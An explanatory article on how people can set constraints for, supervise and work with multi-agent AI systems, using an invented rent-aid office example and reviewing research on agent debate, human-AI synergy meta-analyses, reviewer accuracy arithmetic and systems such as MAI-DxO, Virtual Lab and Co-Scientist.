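# People inside multi-agent AI reasoning: setting constraints, supervising and working with the agents

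## How agents reason together and where a person can take part

A multi-agent reasoning system consists of several AI model instances, or agents, that exchange messages or pieces of work to answer a question or complete a task. Each agent is usually a large language model that runs in a loop and can use tools such as web search. The agents may all run on one model and differ only in their instructions, or they may run on different models. Developers build these systems hoping the agents will catch one another's mistakes or get through more material than a single agent could. This sometimes works, and the cases where it doesn't are the main reason for a person to step in before the work is finished.

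An invented case serves as the example throughout. A city office has money for emergency rent aid and needs rules for handing it out. It uses four agents: a planner divides up the work, a researcher gathers figures and looks up other cities' rules, a critic checks for mistakes, and a writer drafts the text. A manager is responsible for the result and has set two limits. For privacy, the agents may use totals from past applications but no record that identifies a household. For fairness, no rule may put people at a disadvantage because they cannot apply online or in English.

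### Debate

In multi-agent debate, agents answer the same question separately, read one another's answers, revise and finally vote. Suppose the manager asks how many of last year's applicant households fall under a proposed income limit, and the researcher, the critic and the writer debate it. Under the procedure that Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, adopted from earlier work, the debate would run like this:

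1. Each agent gets the question alone and writes an answer with reasons. The researcher arrives at 1,900 households, which is right. The critic and the writer both count repeat applications as separate households and arrive at 2,600.
2. The program that runs the debate sends each agent the other two agents' answers and reasons, in summary if they are too long.
3. Each agent gets the question again, together with its own last answer and an instruction to treat the others' reasoning as additional advice and give an updated answer. The researcher now has two agents against it and may switch to 2,600.
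4. Steps 2 and 3 make up one round. After a fixed number of rounds the program takes the majority answer.

In this basic form, the agents get no new evidence between rounds. They have only the question and one another's text, and nobody goes back to the application files. If the researcher switches, that is harmful conformity, which means adopting another party's answer when that answer is wrong. The wrong answer would have won two to one anyway, but now the vote is unanimous, and a manager who sees only the final answer can't tell that the agents ever disagreed.

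### An orchestrator with workers

In the other common form, the agents divide the work. An orchestrator is an agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. In the city office, the planner is the orchestrator. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working system in which a lead agent analyses the user's query, writes and saves a plan, then creates several worker agents that search in parallel. The workers send back their findings, and the lead agent decides whether to assign more work or write the answer. A final agent matches the claims to their sources.

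The workers' results depend heavily on the orchestrator's instructions. Anthropic found that each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. When the orchestrator asked only for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one worker looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that workers generally do not see the whole task. If the orchestrator divides the task badly, all of their work therefore suffers, and no worker is well placed to notice the mistake.

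On Anthropic's internal research test, the team beat a single agent by 90.2% but used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an ordinary chat. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, holding tools, prompts and computing budget constant. Relative to a single agent, team results ranged from an 80.8% gain on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, to a 70.0% loss on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Errors multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when an orchestrator checked their work before combining it.

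### What goes wrong when agents debate alone

Wynn and colleagues tested debate in groups of three agents, using ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They drew 100 questions from each of three test sets: CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (school and professional subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school maths problems). Each group debated for two rounds, with five random seeds, and the researchers compared the results with a simple vote on the agents' first answers.

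Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 pairings of group and test set, including all ten on CommonSenseQA. The largest drop was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. The largest gain was also on MMLU, where a group with one agent of each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4%. Many of the other differences are only a point or two, within the noise for samples of this size, so the count of 21 is weaker evidence than it seems. The individual answers are stronger evidence, because agents moved from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to drop a right answer when no other agent shared it. Promising the agents a payoff for correct answers did not fix this.

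Some of those switches might have happened without peers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, let five GPT-4o agents answer again without seeing anyone else's answer. On questions where the five had disagreed, 37% of answers changed anyway. Of the answers that did not change, 29% switched to a peer's answer once the agent saw what the others had chosen. Slightly more of these switches corrected an error (349) than introduced one (295), so peer influence looks less harmful here than in Wynn and colleagues' study. Still, majority-vote accuracy was 77.35% whether the agents reconsidered alone or read everyone's full reasoning, and reading the reasoning used 57% more tokens. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found similar results with teams of ten identical small models. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as separate self-correction,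 for equal or lower accuracy. In their worst configuration, reading peers' reasoning led agents to change 70% of previously correct answers.

The broadest comparison, *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), tested three debate methods on nine models and 13 datasets, seven of text and six that add images, with 500 questions sampled from each. Results were mixed. On the text sets, GPT-4o-mini averaged 66.2% with a single answer and 68.7% with standard debate. A vote over five separate answers, without discussion, reached 68.2%, so for this model most of the gain came from having several answers to count. A version of debate that forces one agent to oppose the other averaged only 60.1%.

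Li and colleagues also varied the number of agents and rounds in the debate. Adding rounds helped little, with accuracy wavering or levelling off, but adding agents usually improved it. Going from two agents to six raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on a mathematics set and from 66.6% to 70.2% on a set of maths problems with images. The increase was uneven (four agents did no better than two on the first set), and each result comes from one small model.

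They then sorted 100 failed debates by hand. In 65 of them, the agents had reinforced one another's false assumptions. In another 17, the right answer had come up, but it wasn't selected as the final answer. A person reading the discussion could correct many of those 17 by picking out the right answer. For the 65, reading the discussion may not be enough, and the person has to bring in outside information, such as a document, a count from the files or knowledge of how the office works.

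Debate does much better on some problems. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) tested it on logic puzzles in which agents must work out who is lying. Debate raised the share of puzzles solved from 17% to 69% with four characters, and from 3% to 36% with eight. In these puzzles an agent can check every claim against the others, which is possible for few office questions. A supervising model also settled ties, which may account for part of the gain. Even on these puzzles, a weaker model that faced a wrong majority corrected itself only 3.6% of the time, compared with 30% to 34% for two stronger models.

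Most of these debaters ran on models that are small or dated by the standards of late 2026, so the rates will not be exactly the same for newer models. In the no-peer check by Hao and colleagues, the share of answers that changed ranged from 12% for one newer model to 74% for another. Stronger agents may well conform less, but the evidence would still be limited because all of these debate experiments used questions with an answer key.

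Evidence can settle a factual question, such as how many households fall under an income limit. A value question is about what ought to count or who should come first, such as whether aid should go to families with children before it goes to the households nearest eviction. Agents can set out the consequences of either choice, but a vote among them shows only which option the models tend to pick, and nobody in the city has given them the authority to decide.

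### Five points at which a person can enter

In *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) sort human feedback by whether it comes before, during or after the task. A finer division is more useful for a team of agents, and the table applies it to the rent-aid office.

| Point of entry | What the manager sees | What the manager can change | When an error comes to light |
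|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and constraints | The task itself; no agent has done any work yet | The goal, the privacy and fairness limits, the files the agents may open | Before any work starts, if the manager foresees it |
| Editing the plan | The planner's list of steps and the agent assigned to each | Steps, sources, order, who does what | Before the first step runs |
| Contributing to the discussion | The agents' answers and reasons as they appear | Facts, priorities, the course of the discussion | In the same round or step, if the manager is watching |
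| Approving an action | One proposed action, such as e-mailing the draft to landlords | Whether it goes ahead | Just before it takes effect, after the reasoning behind it is over |
| Reviewing the output | The finished draft, perhaps with a record of how it came about | The wording, or the manager can send it back | After all the work, and after any action already taken |

A constraint is a limit that people set on what the agents may do or conclude, even if the agents do worse at the task as a result. Setting one at the start means no work has to be redone, but people have to foresee what to limit. A manager who forgets that the researcher can open the case files will not think to forbid it. Even a well-written constraint can be lost as work passes from agent to agent, and a section below covers this problem.

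*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) is a research prototype that covers the later points. An orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, write code and handle files, and it treats the user as another member of the team. It first shows the user a plan in plain language, and nothing runs until the user accepts it. In a study with 12 people, participants often edited the plan, usually to add preferences that the agents had no access to. Value questions first become visible in the plan, where a step such as "rank applicants by amount of rent owed" already reflects a judgment about who should come first.

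Editing an agent's plan also carries risks. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. Taking part helped them fix flawed plans and mistakes in execution, but in some tasks their edits made the plan worse, and plausible plans led them to trust the agent when it was wrong. Each task involved only a single agent, and nothing suggests that people would find a plan for four agents easier to judge.

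While Magentic-UI is running, a user can pause the agents, correct them or take over the browser, and the orchestrator can ask the user for help. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 162 research tasks, using an AI model as a proxy for the user. The agents completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with a proxy that had background information on each task. They asked the proxy for help in only 10% of tasks. Part of the gain came from the proxy itself, which supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) also warn in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* that real people are less uniform than proxies.

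A single correct participant in a debate may not persuade the others. Hao and colleagues controlled what four peers told an agent. The agent answered correctly 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were, and 89.2% when three were. Those peers were AI agents, and a designer can give a person's message more weight than theirs. But if the manager's correction, "you have counted some households twice", reaches the agents as just another opinion, they may outvote it.

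Approval gives the user a narrower role. In Magentic-UI, the developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user before "always" actions, runs "never" actions without asking, and lets an AI judge decide whether to ask about the rest. The user can only say yes or no, and four of the 12 participants wanted a third option. Half of the participants thought that adding an item to a shopping cart shouldn't need approval. For the city office, an approval step could stop the draft from going out to landlords. It would do little to check the figure of 2,600 in the draft, because the request shows the e-mail but not the count behind the figure.

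The remaining opportunity is the review at the end, where the manager can see the most but has the least time to go through it. The danger here is overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats overreliance as a behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust, and includes delegating a task that the person should have kept. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, under-reliance. Both errors help explain why adding a person does not reliably improve the result, as the next section reports. People can also over-rely on an AI while paying attention. One Magentic-UI participant noticed that the agents were taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site, remarked that this defeated the point, and then said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The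 rent-aid manager would have less evidence of a problem, because the draft gives 2,600 households, all three agents support that figure, and the researcher's 1,900 appears only in the record of the first round.

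## Deciding whether a person will improve the result

A manager reviews the rent-aid draft, which contains an incorrect figure of 2,600 households that three agents agreed on. The review is worth doing if the manager catches errors like this one more often than he or she changes something that was right. Both happen in experiments, and even a conscientious reviewer can make the AI's work worse.

### Augmentation and synergy

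Augmentation means that people working with AI do better than people working alone. Synergy means that they also do better than AI working alone. Suppose the office sorts 100 past applications into eligible and ineligible. The manager alone gets 60 right, the agents alone get 80, and the manager working with the agents gets 75. This is augmentation, because the manager gets 15 more right than alone, but it isn't synergy, because the office would have got five more right by using the agents alone.

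The right comparison depends on the decision. A city deciding whether to give its staff AI needs to compare staff using AI with staff working alone, which measures augmentation. A city that already runs the agents and is deciding whether a manager should check them needs to compare the checked agents with the agents alone. This comparison tests for synergy if the agents perform better than the manager would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) notes that many studies measure only augmentation. Yet most people who discuss the potential of human-AI teams mean synergy, since otherwise they would just use the better of the two.

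### What two meta-analyses found

The same three researchers returned to the question in October 2026. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. A pooling of this kind, or meta-analysis, has to put its results on a common scale, because one experiment may count correct diagnoses while another times programmers. The researchers used Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups' average scores in units of how much individual scores vary:

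g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / S

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, and S is the standard deviation of the scores, pooled across both groups. J corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the gap. It is close to 1 − 3/(4d − 1), where d is the total number of participants minus two. For two groups of 20, J is 0.98. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of about five points.

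On average, people with AI beat people alone by g = 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.61. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. Only 54 experiments, which supplied 171 of the results, also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, with g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrank the loss to −0.20.

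Adding these two averages would not reliably give the AI's lead over people, because the second comes from a small subset of experiments that may differ from the rest. The synergy test is also slightly biased against the combination, because when people and AI perform about equally well alone, whichever scored higher by chance becomes the baseline.

AI agents did most of the reviewing. The search started from 1,759 records, and an agent then followed citations backwards and forwards from every paper that qualified, raising the total to 15,495. GPT-6.1 Sol screened titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. GPT-6 Astra then read the full texts, kept 420 and extracted the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes. The cycle repeats on a schedule, so the figures will change as new papers come in.

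The researchers registered their rules in advance and checked 30 papers themselves at each step, as what they call a sanity check. A third model from another company, Claude Fable 5.1, re-examined its own samples of 30. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. Finding no errors in 30 papers is reassuring, but as many as one paper in ten could still contain mistakes.

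The 2024 meta-analysis covered experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, before most research on generative AI, and the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Results compared with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Results compared with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |
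| Average g against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Average g against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Variation beyond sampling error (I²), people alone | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| Variation beyond sampling error (I²), better of the two | 97.7% | 93.8% |

The older study included only experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the combination, 106 in all, so its synergy figure is based on more results than the newer study's. Both analyses find augmentation without synergy, which makes the pattern hard to attribute to one generation of AI. Publication bias is also a poor explanation for the missing synergy, because journals would be more likely to favour studies in which the combination did best. It could have inflated the augmentation figures, though, since smaller experiments in both analyses tended to report larger gains over people alone.

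The I² rows matter most to anyone planning a particular system. I² is the share of the variation among results that sampling error doesn't explain, and it is above 90% in every row. The results vary because the experiments used different tasks, people and AI systems. The rent-aid office therefore can't tell from the average of −0.35 whether its own manager will help.

### Which party is better alone

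Both meta-analyses looked for features of the experiments that might explain why the results varied. In the 2024 analysis, the clearest was whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI did, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54) but better than people alone (g = 0.74).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier set of experiments in which participants saw a problem and the AI's prediction, sometimes with a note on how accurate the AI was, and then gave their own answer. The interface and the pool of participants were the same across tasks, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time in both of the tasks described here. People spotting fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people got 81%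 right alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

Their explanation is a hypothesis that people who are good at a task may also be good at noticing when the AI is wrong. Malone made the same point in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, an article about the study. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 data, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People who are bad at spotting fake reviews have little basis for deciding whether to overrule a better detector.

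The 2026 results support only half of this. People with AI again beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but Vaccaro and colleagues did not find a wide margin when the people were stronger. In that case, augmentation and synergy both compare people with AI to people alone, so a gain like the 0.46 found in 2024 should have appeared. An expert who adds generative AI therefore can't count on the gain that the bird-watchers got.

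The type of task also matters. In the 2024 data, the combination showed a loss on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and a gain on creation tasks, where they produce something open-ended such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain is based on only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. A likely reason is that creation tasks mix parts that need insight with routine parts, so people and AI can each contribute. In the newer data, the AI outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, and the two were about level on creation tasks. Most of the combination's gain over people alone therefore came from decision tasks, where a stronger AI could help them more.

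At the rent-aid office, sorting applications by a written rule is a decision task, and drafting the rules is a creation task. On this evidence, the manager is more likely to improve the draft than the sorting.

In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which people and AI took different parts of the task showed more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that fixed the division in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been chance. Experiments in which the AI explained its answers also showed more augmentation in 2026 (p = 0.002), whereas the 2024 analysis found no effect from explanations.

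The evidence for either pattern is not yet strong enough to rely on. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap. Experiments that divide the work may also have used better-prepared participants or easier tasks. The researchers treat both patterns as ideas to test in controlled experiments.

### When a reviewer raises accuracy

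The averages leave open what would make a reviewer useful in a given office, and a little arithmetic helps. Let a be the system's accuracy, meaning the share of answers it gets right without a reviewer. Let c be the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer puts right, and let s be the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Out of all answers, the reviewer gains (1 − a)c and loses as, so

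net change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − as

Suppose the agents answer 1,000 questions, and the manager corrects 30% of their errors and spoils 5% of their right answers (c = 0.30, s = 0.05). If the agents are 70% accurate, the manager corrects 90 of the 300 wrong answers and spoils 35 of the 700 right ones, which raises accuracy to 75.5%. If the agents are 90% accurate, the same manager corrects 30 of the 100 wrong answers but spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, which lowers accuracy to 88.5%.

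The reviewer leaves accuracy unchanged when s = c(1 − a)/a. The last column of the table gives this limit on s for a reviewer who corrects 30% of errors.

| Accuracy without a reviewer | Accuracy after review (c = 0.30, s = 0.05) | Largest share of right answers the reviewer can spoil without lowering accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.0% | 20.0% |
| 70% | 75.5% | 12.9% |
| 80% | 82.0% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 3.3% |
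| 95% | 91.8% | 1.6% |

Equivalently, a reviewer helps as long as the system's accuracy is below c/(c + s), which is about 86% for this manager. If the agents improve past that limit, the same review step that used to improve results starts to make them worse.

The hotel and bird experiments fit this account. Participants saw the AI's prediction before deciding, so they were in effect reviewing a system with 73% accuracy. On fake reviews, their accuracy was four points lower than the AI's, so they must have rejected at least 5.5% of its right answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors. If they corrected 20% of the errors, they rejected about 13% of the right answers. On birds, their accuracy was 17 points higher than the AI's, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors.

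The formula also shows why a person's own ability matters so much. A reviewer who can't tell good answers from bad might replace a random share r of them with his or her own, which are right with probability h. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the system's, then c = rh and s = r(1 − h), and the net change is r(h − a). Random overruling therefore helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system. On the hotel reviews, where people scored 55% and the AI 73%, overruling about 22% of the answers at random would produce the four-point loss. On the birds, random overruling could not have lifted the result above the 81% that people reached alone. The participants reached 90% because they chose well which answers to overrule.

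A reviewer who is weaker than the system overall can still help by overruling it where it is wrong. In the rent-aid office, the manager may be bad at counting households but may know that one housing association files every application twice. The manager can use that knowledge to correct the double count, but it is no reason to change the other figures.

Narrowing the review has a similar effect. If the agents disagreed on 200 of the same 1,000 answers, 120 of those 200 might be right, along with 780 of the other 800. A manager who reviews only the 200, with the same c and s, corrects 24 answers and spoils six. Accuracy rises from 90% to 91.8%, whereas reviewing everything lowered it to 88.5%. The numbers are invented, and the gain depends on errors being more common where the agents disagree. The debates in the previous section show that agents can also agree on a wrong answer, as they did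 on the 2,600 households.

Both c and s depend on the reviewer, the errors there are to find and what the reviewer gets to see, so the evidence from one person and one AI may not carry over to a group of agents. A critic agent that works well removes the obvious mistakes first. The remaining errors are the ones that several agents missed, and they may reach the manager with a consensus behind them. If adding a critic raises accuracy from 70% to 90% but halves the manager's chance of catching an error, from 30% to 15%, the manager's review then improves accuracy only if it spoils fewer than 1.7% of the right answers. On the other hand, a record of which agent disagreed, and why, could raise c above what is possible when the reviewer sees only a single AI's answer. Most of the pooled experiments pair one person with one AI, so they can't show which of these effects is larger.

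### A system that far outscored physicians

In medical diagnosis, the gap between system and reviewer can become very wide. MAI-DxO, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, works through a case step by step, as a doctor would. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, another picks tests, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. After debating, the panel asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis. A separate model, the gatekeeper, holds the case file and releases only the findings the panel asks for.

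The panel already does some of what a human reviewer would do. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. Without the panel, the underlying model focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered tests including a brain scan, and reached a wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available to a hospital patient in its first round, asked about hand sanitizer, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

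Microsoft published a newer version of the study in *Science* on 22 October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 cases of patients who came through an emergency department, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

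Most of that lead comes from the underlying model. GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, scored 78.9% on the journal cases, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which draws on TechCrunch's coverage. The panel added about four points and cut the estimated cost per case by about $3,000, from $8,400. On the emergency cases, it did not significantly improve accuracy or cost. It helped a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, much more, raising its score from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

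The physicians' score depends heavily on the conditions they worked under. Without reference materials they scored only 22%, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). They also worked alone, whereas specialists or whole teams usually take on cases this hard, and the study tested neither. The specialists or teams a hospital would otherwise use would probably score well above 36%, but whether they would come near 83% is unknown.

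We still lack a comparison that includes physicians working with MAI-DxO, which is needed to judge whether human involvement improves the result. The reported *Science* results compare the system with physicians working alone. The 2025 version could not include a combined group because Nori and colleagues told their 21 physicians not to use language models or search engines, partly to stop them from looking up the published answers. Microsoft will next test the system in the emergency waiting rooms of a Boston hospital, according to Lapid, in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*. Patients who agree will use the system alongside their standard treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions, so this test will also measure the two separately.

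The study therefore gives values for a and for the physicians' own accuracy, but not for c or s. At 83.2% accuracy, a physician who corrected 30% of the system's errors would make the results worse overall if they also spoiled more than 6% of its correct diagnoses. Overruling 10% of the diagnoses at random would lower accuracy by nearly five percentage points if the physician's and the system's errors were unrelated, though physicians do not overrule at random. The system missed about 51 of the 304 journal cases, and it would be useful to know how many of those a physician could correct after reading the panel's reasoning.

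A physician might also help before there is a diagnosis to review, by collecting the facts it will depend on. The gatekeeper gives truthful answers from a case file that human clinicians compiled. In the hand-sanitizer case, the panel's question immediately revealed that the simulated patient had swallowed some. A real patient might deny it, and someone at the bedside would have to notice the hesitation. The journal cases also included no healthy patients, so the 2025 study could not measure how often the system would find a disease in someone who had none. A high benchmark score is good evidence against routinely second-guessing the system's diagnoses, but much weaker evidence about who should collect the facts that go into them.

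### Reasons other than accuracy

The formula counts every error as equal, but some errors do more harm than others. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions a rare error can be extremely harmful, so it may make sense to keep people in the process if they prevent some of those errors, even where the AI is more accurate on average. In the example at 90% accuracy, the manager corrected 30 wrong answers and spoiled 45 right ones. The review is still worthwhile if the errors the manager corrected would have done, on average, more than one and a half times as much harm as the errors the manager introduced. Wrongly refusing a family that is days from eviction does far more harm than paying a household slightly too much. The office would have to check, though, that the manager catches the wrongful refusals and not mainly the small overpayments.

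Law, ethics or safety may also rule out full automation. Augmentation is then the right measure, however well the agents score on their own.

Two other reasons to involve a person, legitimacy and accountability, have nothing to do with errors. Legitimacy depends on whether the decision-maker has the right to decide and whether those affected have reason to accept the decision. Accountability means that someone has to explain the decision, answer for it and correct it if it was wrong. Neither meta-analysis measures legitimacy or accountability, since both pool scores such as accuracy, speed and quality. Even if an experiment found that removing the manager raised accuracy by two points, the city would still not know whether it may remove the manager.

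Nobody can measure a, c or s on value questions, such as which households should come first, and a high score on other tasks would not give the agents the authority to decide them. Similarly, in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) expects AI to automate much of science but still judges human scientists superior in moral responsibility and in identifying important questions.

When legitimacy requires a person, the formula can still be used to estimate how many more errors will result. At 90% accuracy, having the manager review every application leads to 15 more wrong decisions per 1,000. A city might accept that so that every applicant gets a human decision, but it should do so knowingly, because those errors harm 15 households. It might do better to give the manager work that requires authority, such as setting the order of priority and hearing appeals, and leave the routine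 sorting to the agents. The manager's weaker counting would then do little damage, and applicants would still have someone who answers to them.

Accountability also requires that the person can change the outcome. If the manager signs 400 decisions in an afternoon and has no time to open a file, the letters carry the manager's name, but the manager couldn't explain to a refused applicant why the refusal was right.

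## Dividing the planning and the work between people and agents

A manager who signs 400 letters in an afternoon has the wrong share of the work. The agents could do the sorting while the manager sets priorities, supplies facts about the office or decides the hard cases. Working systems already divide tasks in similar ways. In some research teams, a scientist sets the question and comes back for the results. In one medical system, agents interview the patient but are not allowed to give a diagnosis. Most of the studies measured how well the people and agents performed together, and only a few can show how much the person contributed.

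### Setting the question and choosing among the results

The Virtual Lab is a team of agents modelled on a university research group. Scientists at Stanford University and CZ Biohub San Francisco presented it in *Nature* in July 2025. The researcher gives a problem to a lead agent, the principal investigator, which decides what specialists the project needs and creates them. Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) reports that every team also includes a critic, and that the researchers set a budget limit to rule out ideas they could not afford to test. The agents then hold meetings. According to Freethink's *Inside the “Virtual Lab” where AIs and humans collaborate*, the researcher sets the agenda and number of rounds for each meeting, and can add questions that the agents must answer by the end.

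The researchers asked the team for proteins that bind to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents chose nanobodies, which are smaller than antibodies and therefore easier to model on a computer. They also designed the method, described in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary on the study. The method started from four known nanobodies. One AI model scored possible mutations, a second predicted the structure of the mutated protein, and a third program refined it. Then 92 designs were selected using a weighted score. Scientists made and tested these in a physical laboratory, and two bound to recent variants, according to CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*.

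By CZ Biohub's count, people contributed only about 1% of the words in the meetings, but that figure understates their part. They chose the problem, built the agents' tools and did the laboratory work, and a one-line agenda can determine what the agents discuss for the next hundred messages. The count also excludes what people read. Every meeting produces a transcript so that people can follow the project and redirect it, but James Zou, who led the study, says the agents have held hundreds of discussions by the time Zou has had a morning coffee. Nobody could check all of those transcripts. The two nanobodies also came from one project with one level of supervision, so we can't tell from them whether more or less supervision would have produced better ones.

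Google's Co-Scientist lets the scientist step in at more points. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor agent that directs six kinds of specialist agent. The scientist writes a research goal, with any constraints and preferences, and can attach earlier papers. The agents propose hypotheses, review them and rank them in a tournament. In each match, an agent compares two hypotheses, using a simulated debate for the stronger ones, and the winner gains points under the Elo system used in chess. Another agent reworks the leading hypotheses into new ones, which also enter the tournament. Meanwhile, the scientist can refine the goal, review hypotheses or add their own. At the end, the scientist chooses which hypotheses to test.

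In one project, agents looked for approved drugs that might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia. An expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours reviewing the results. Oncologists received the 30 top-ranked candidates and chose five for laboratory tests, in which three inhibited leukaemia cells. In a second run, the agents worked without expert feedback and looked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease. Experts then picked three drugs, and only one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for non-cancerous control cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug would harm the control cells before it worked against those lines.

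*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that results like these support only the narrow claim that the system generated candidates that did well in cell experiments under expert guidance. How much the experts contributed is unknown. To find out, the laboratory would have had to test some of the 25 candidates that the oncologists passed over.

Gottweis and colleagues offer some evidence on the value of an expert's ideas. Seven biomedical experts set 15 research problems and wrote down their best guess at a solution to each. When the agents worked on improving these guesses, the results at first scored about as well as the agents' own hypotheses, and later scored higher. A good idea from a person may therefore add something that extra computing doesn't. However, these scores came from a tournament that relied on the AI's own judgement. When experts ranked Co-Scientist against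 three single models on 11 of the problems, it had the best average rank of the four, but that rank was 2.36, close to the 2.5 that random ranking would give.

In May 2026, *Nature* published the Co-Scientist study and one on a similar system, Robin. Both teams stress that a scientist would always be in the loop, according to Nature Asia. Still, agents are doing more of the work. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, by Schmidgall and a large Google team (2026), describes connecting Co-Scientist to a partly automated reactor. The agents designed a safe route to a type of very thin material, and the reactor produced a layered material with key structural similarities to it. If agents come to run such equipment themselves, scientists will lose a natural point at which to decide whether an idea is worth trying.

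### Giving feedback after every stage

Of the papers on these research systems, only *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares a supervised mode with an unsupervised one. A researcher supplies an idea for a machine-learning study, and agents with roles such as doctoral student, engineer and professor carry it out in seven stages, from searching the literature to revising the report. In autonomous mode, nobody steps in after the idea is supplied. In co-pilot mode, the agents stop at the end of each stage, and the researcher either lets them continue or has them repeat the stage with notes, for example to include a paper they missed.

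Outside reviewers scored the resulting papers on the scales used by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The co-pilot papers used the model o1-mini for every stage except the literature search, so the table also gives the scores for o1-mini alone in autonomous mode.

| Score from human reviewers | Autonomous, average of three models | Autonomous, o1-mini | Co-pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (out of 10) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.38 |
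| Quality (out of 4) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.75 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.63 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| Contribution (out of 4) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.13 |

Papers produced with feedback were better executed and clearer, but their findings were no more important. Even the co-pilot papers scored well below 5.85, the average for papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2024.

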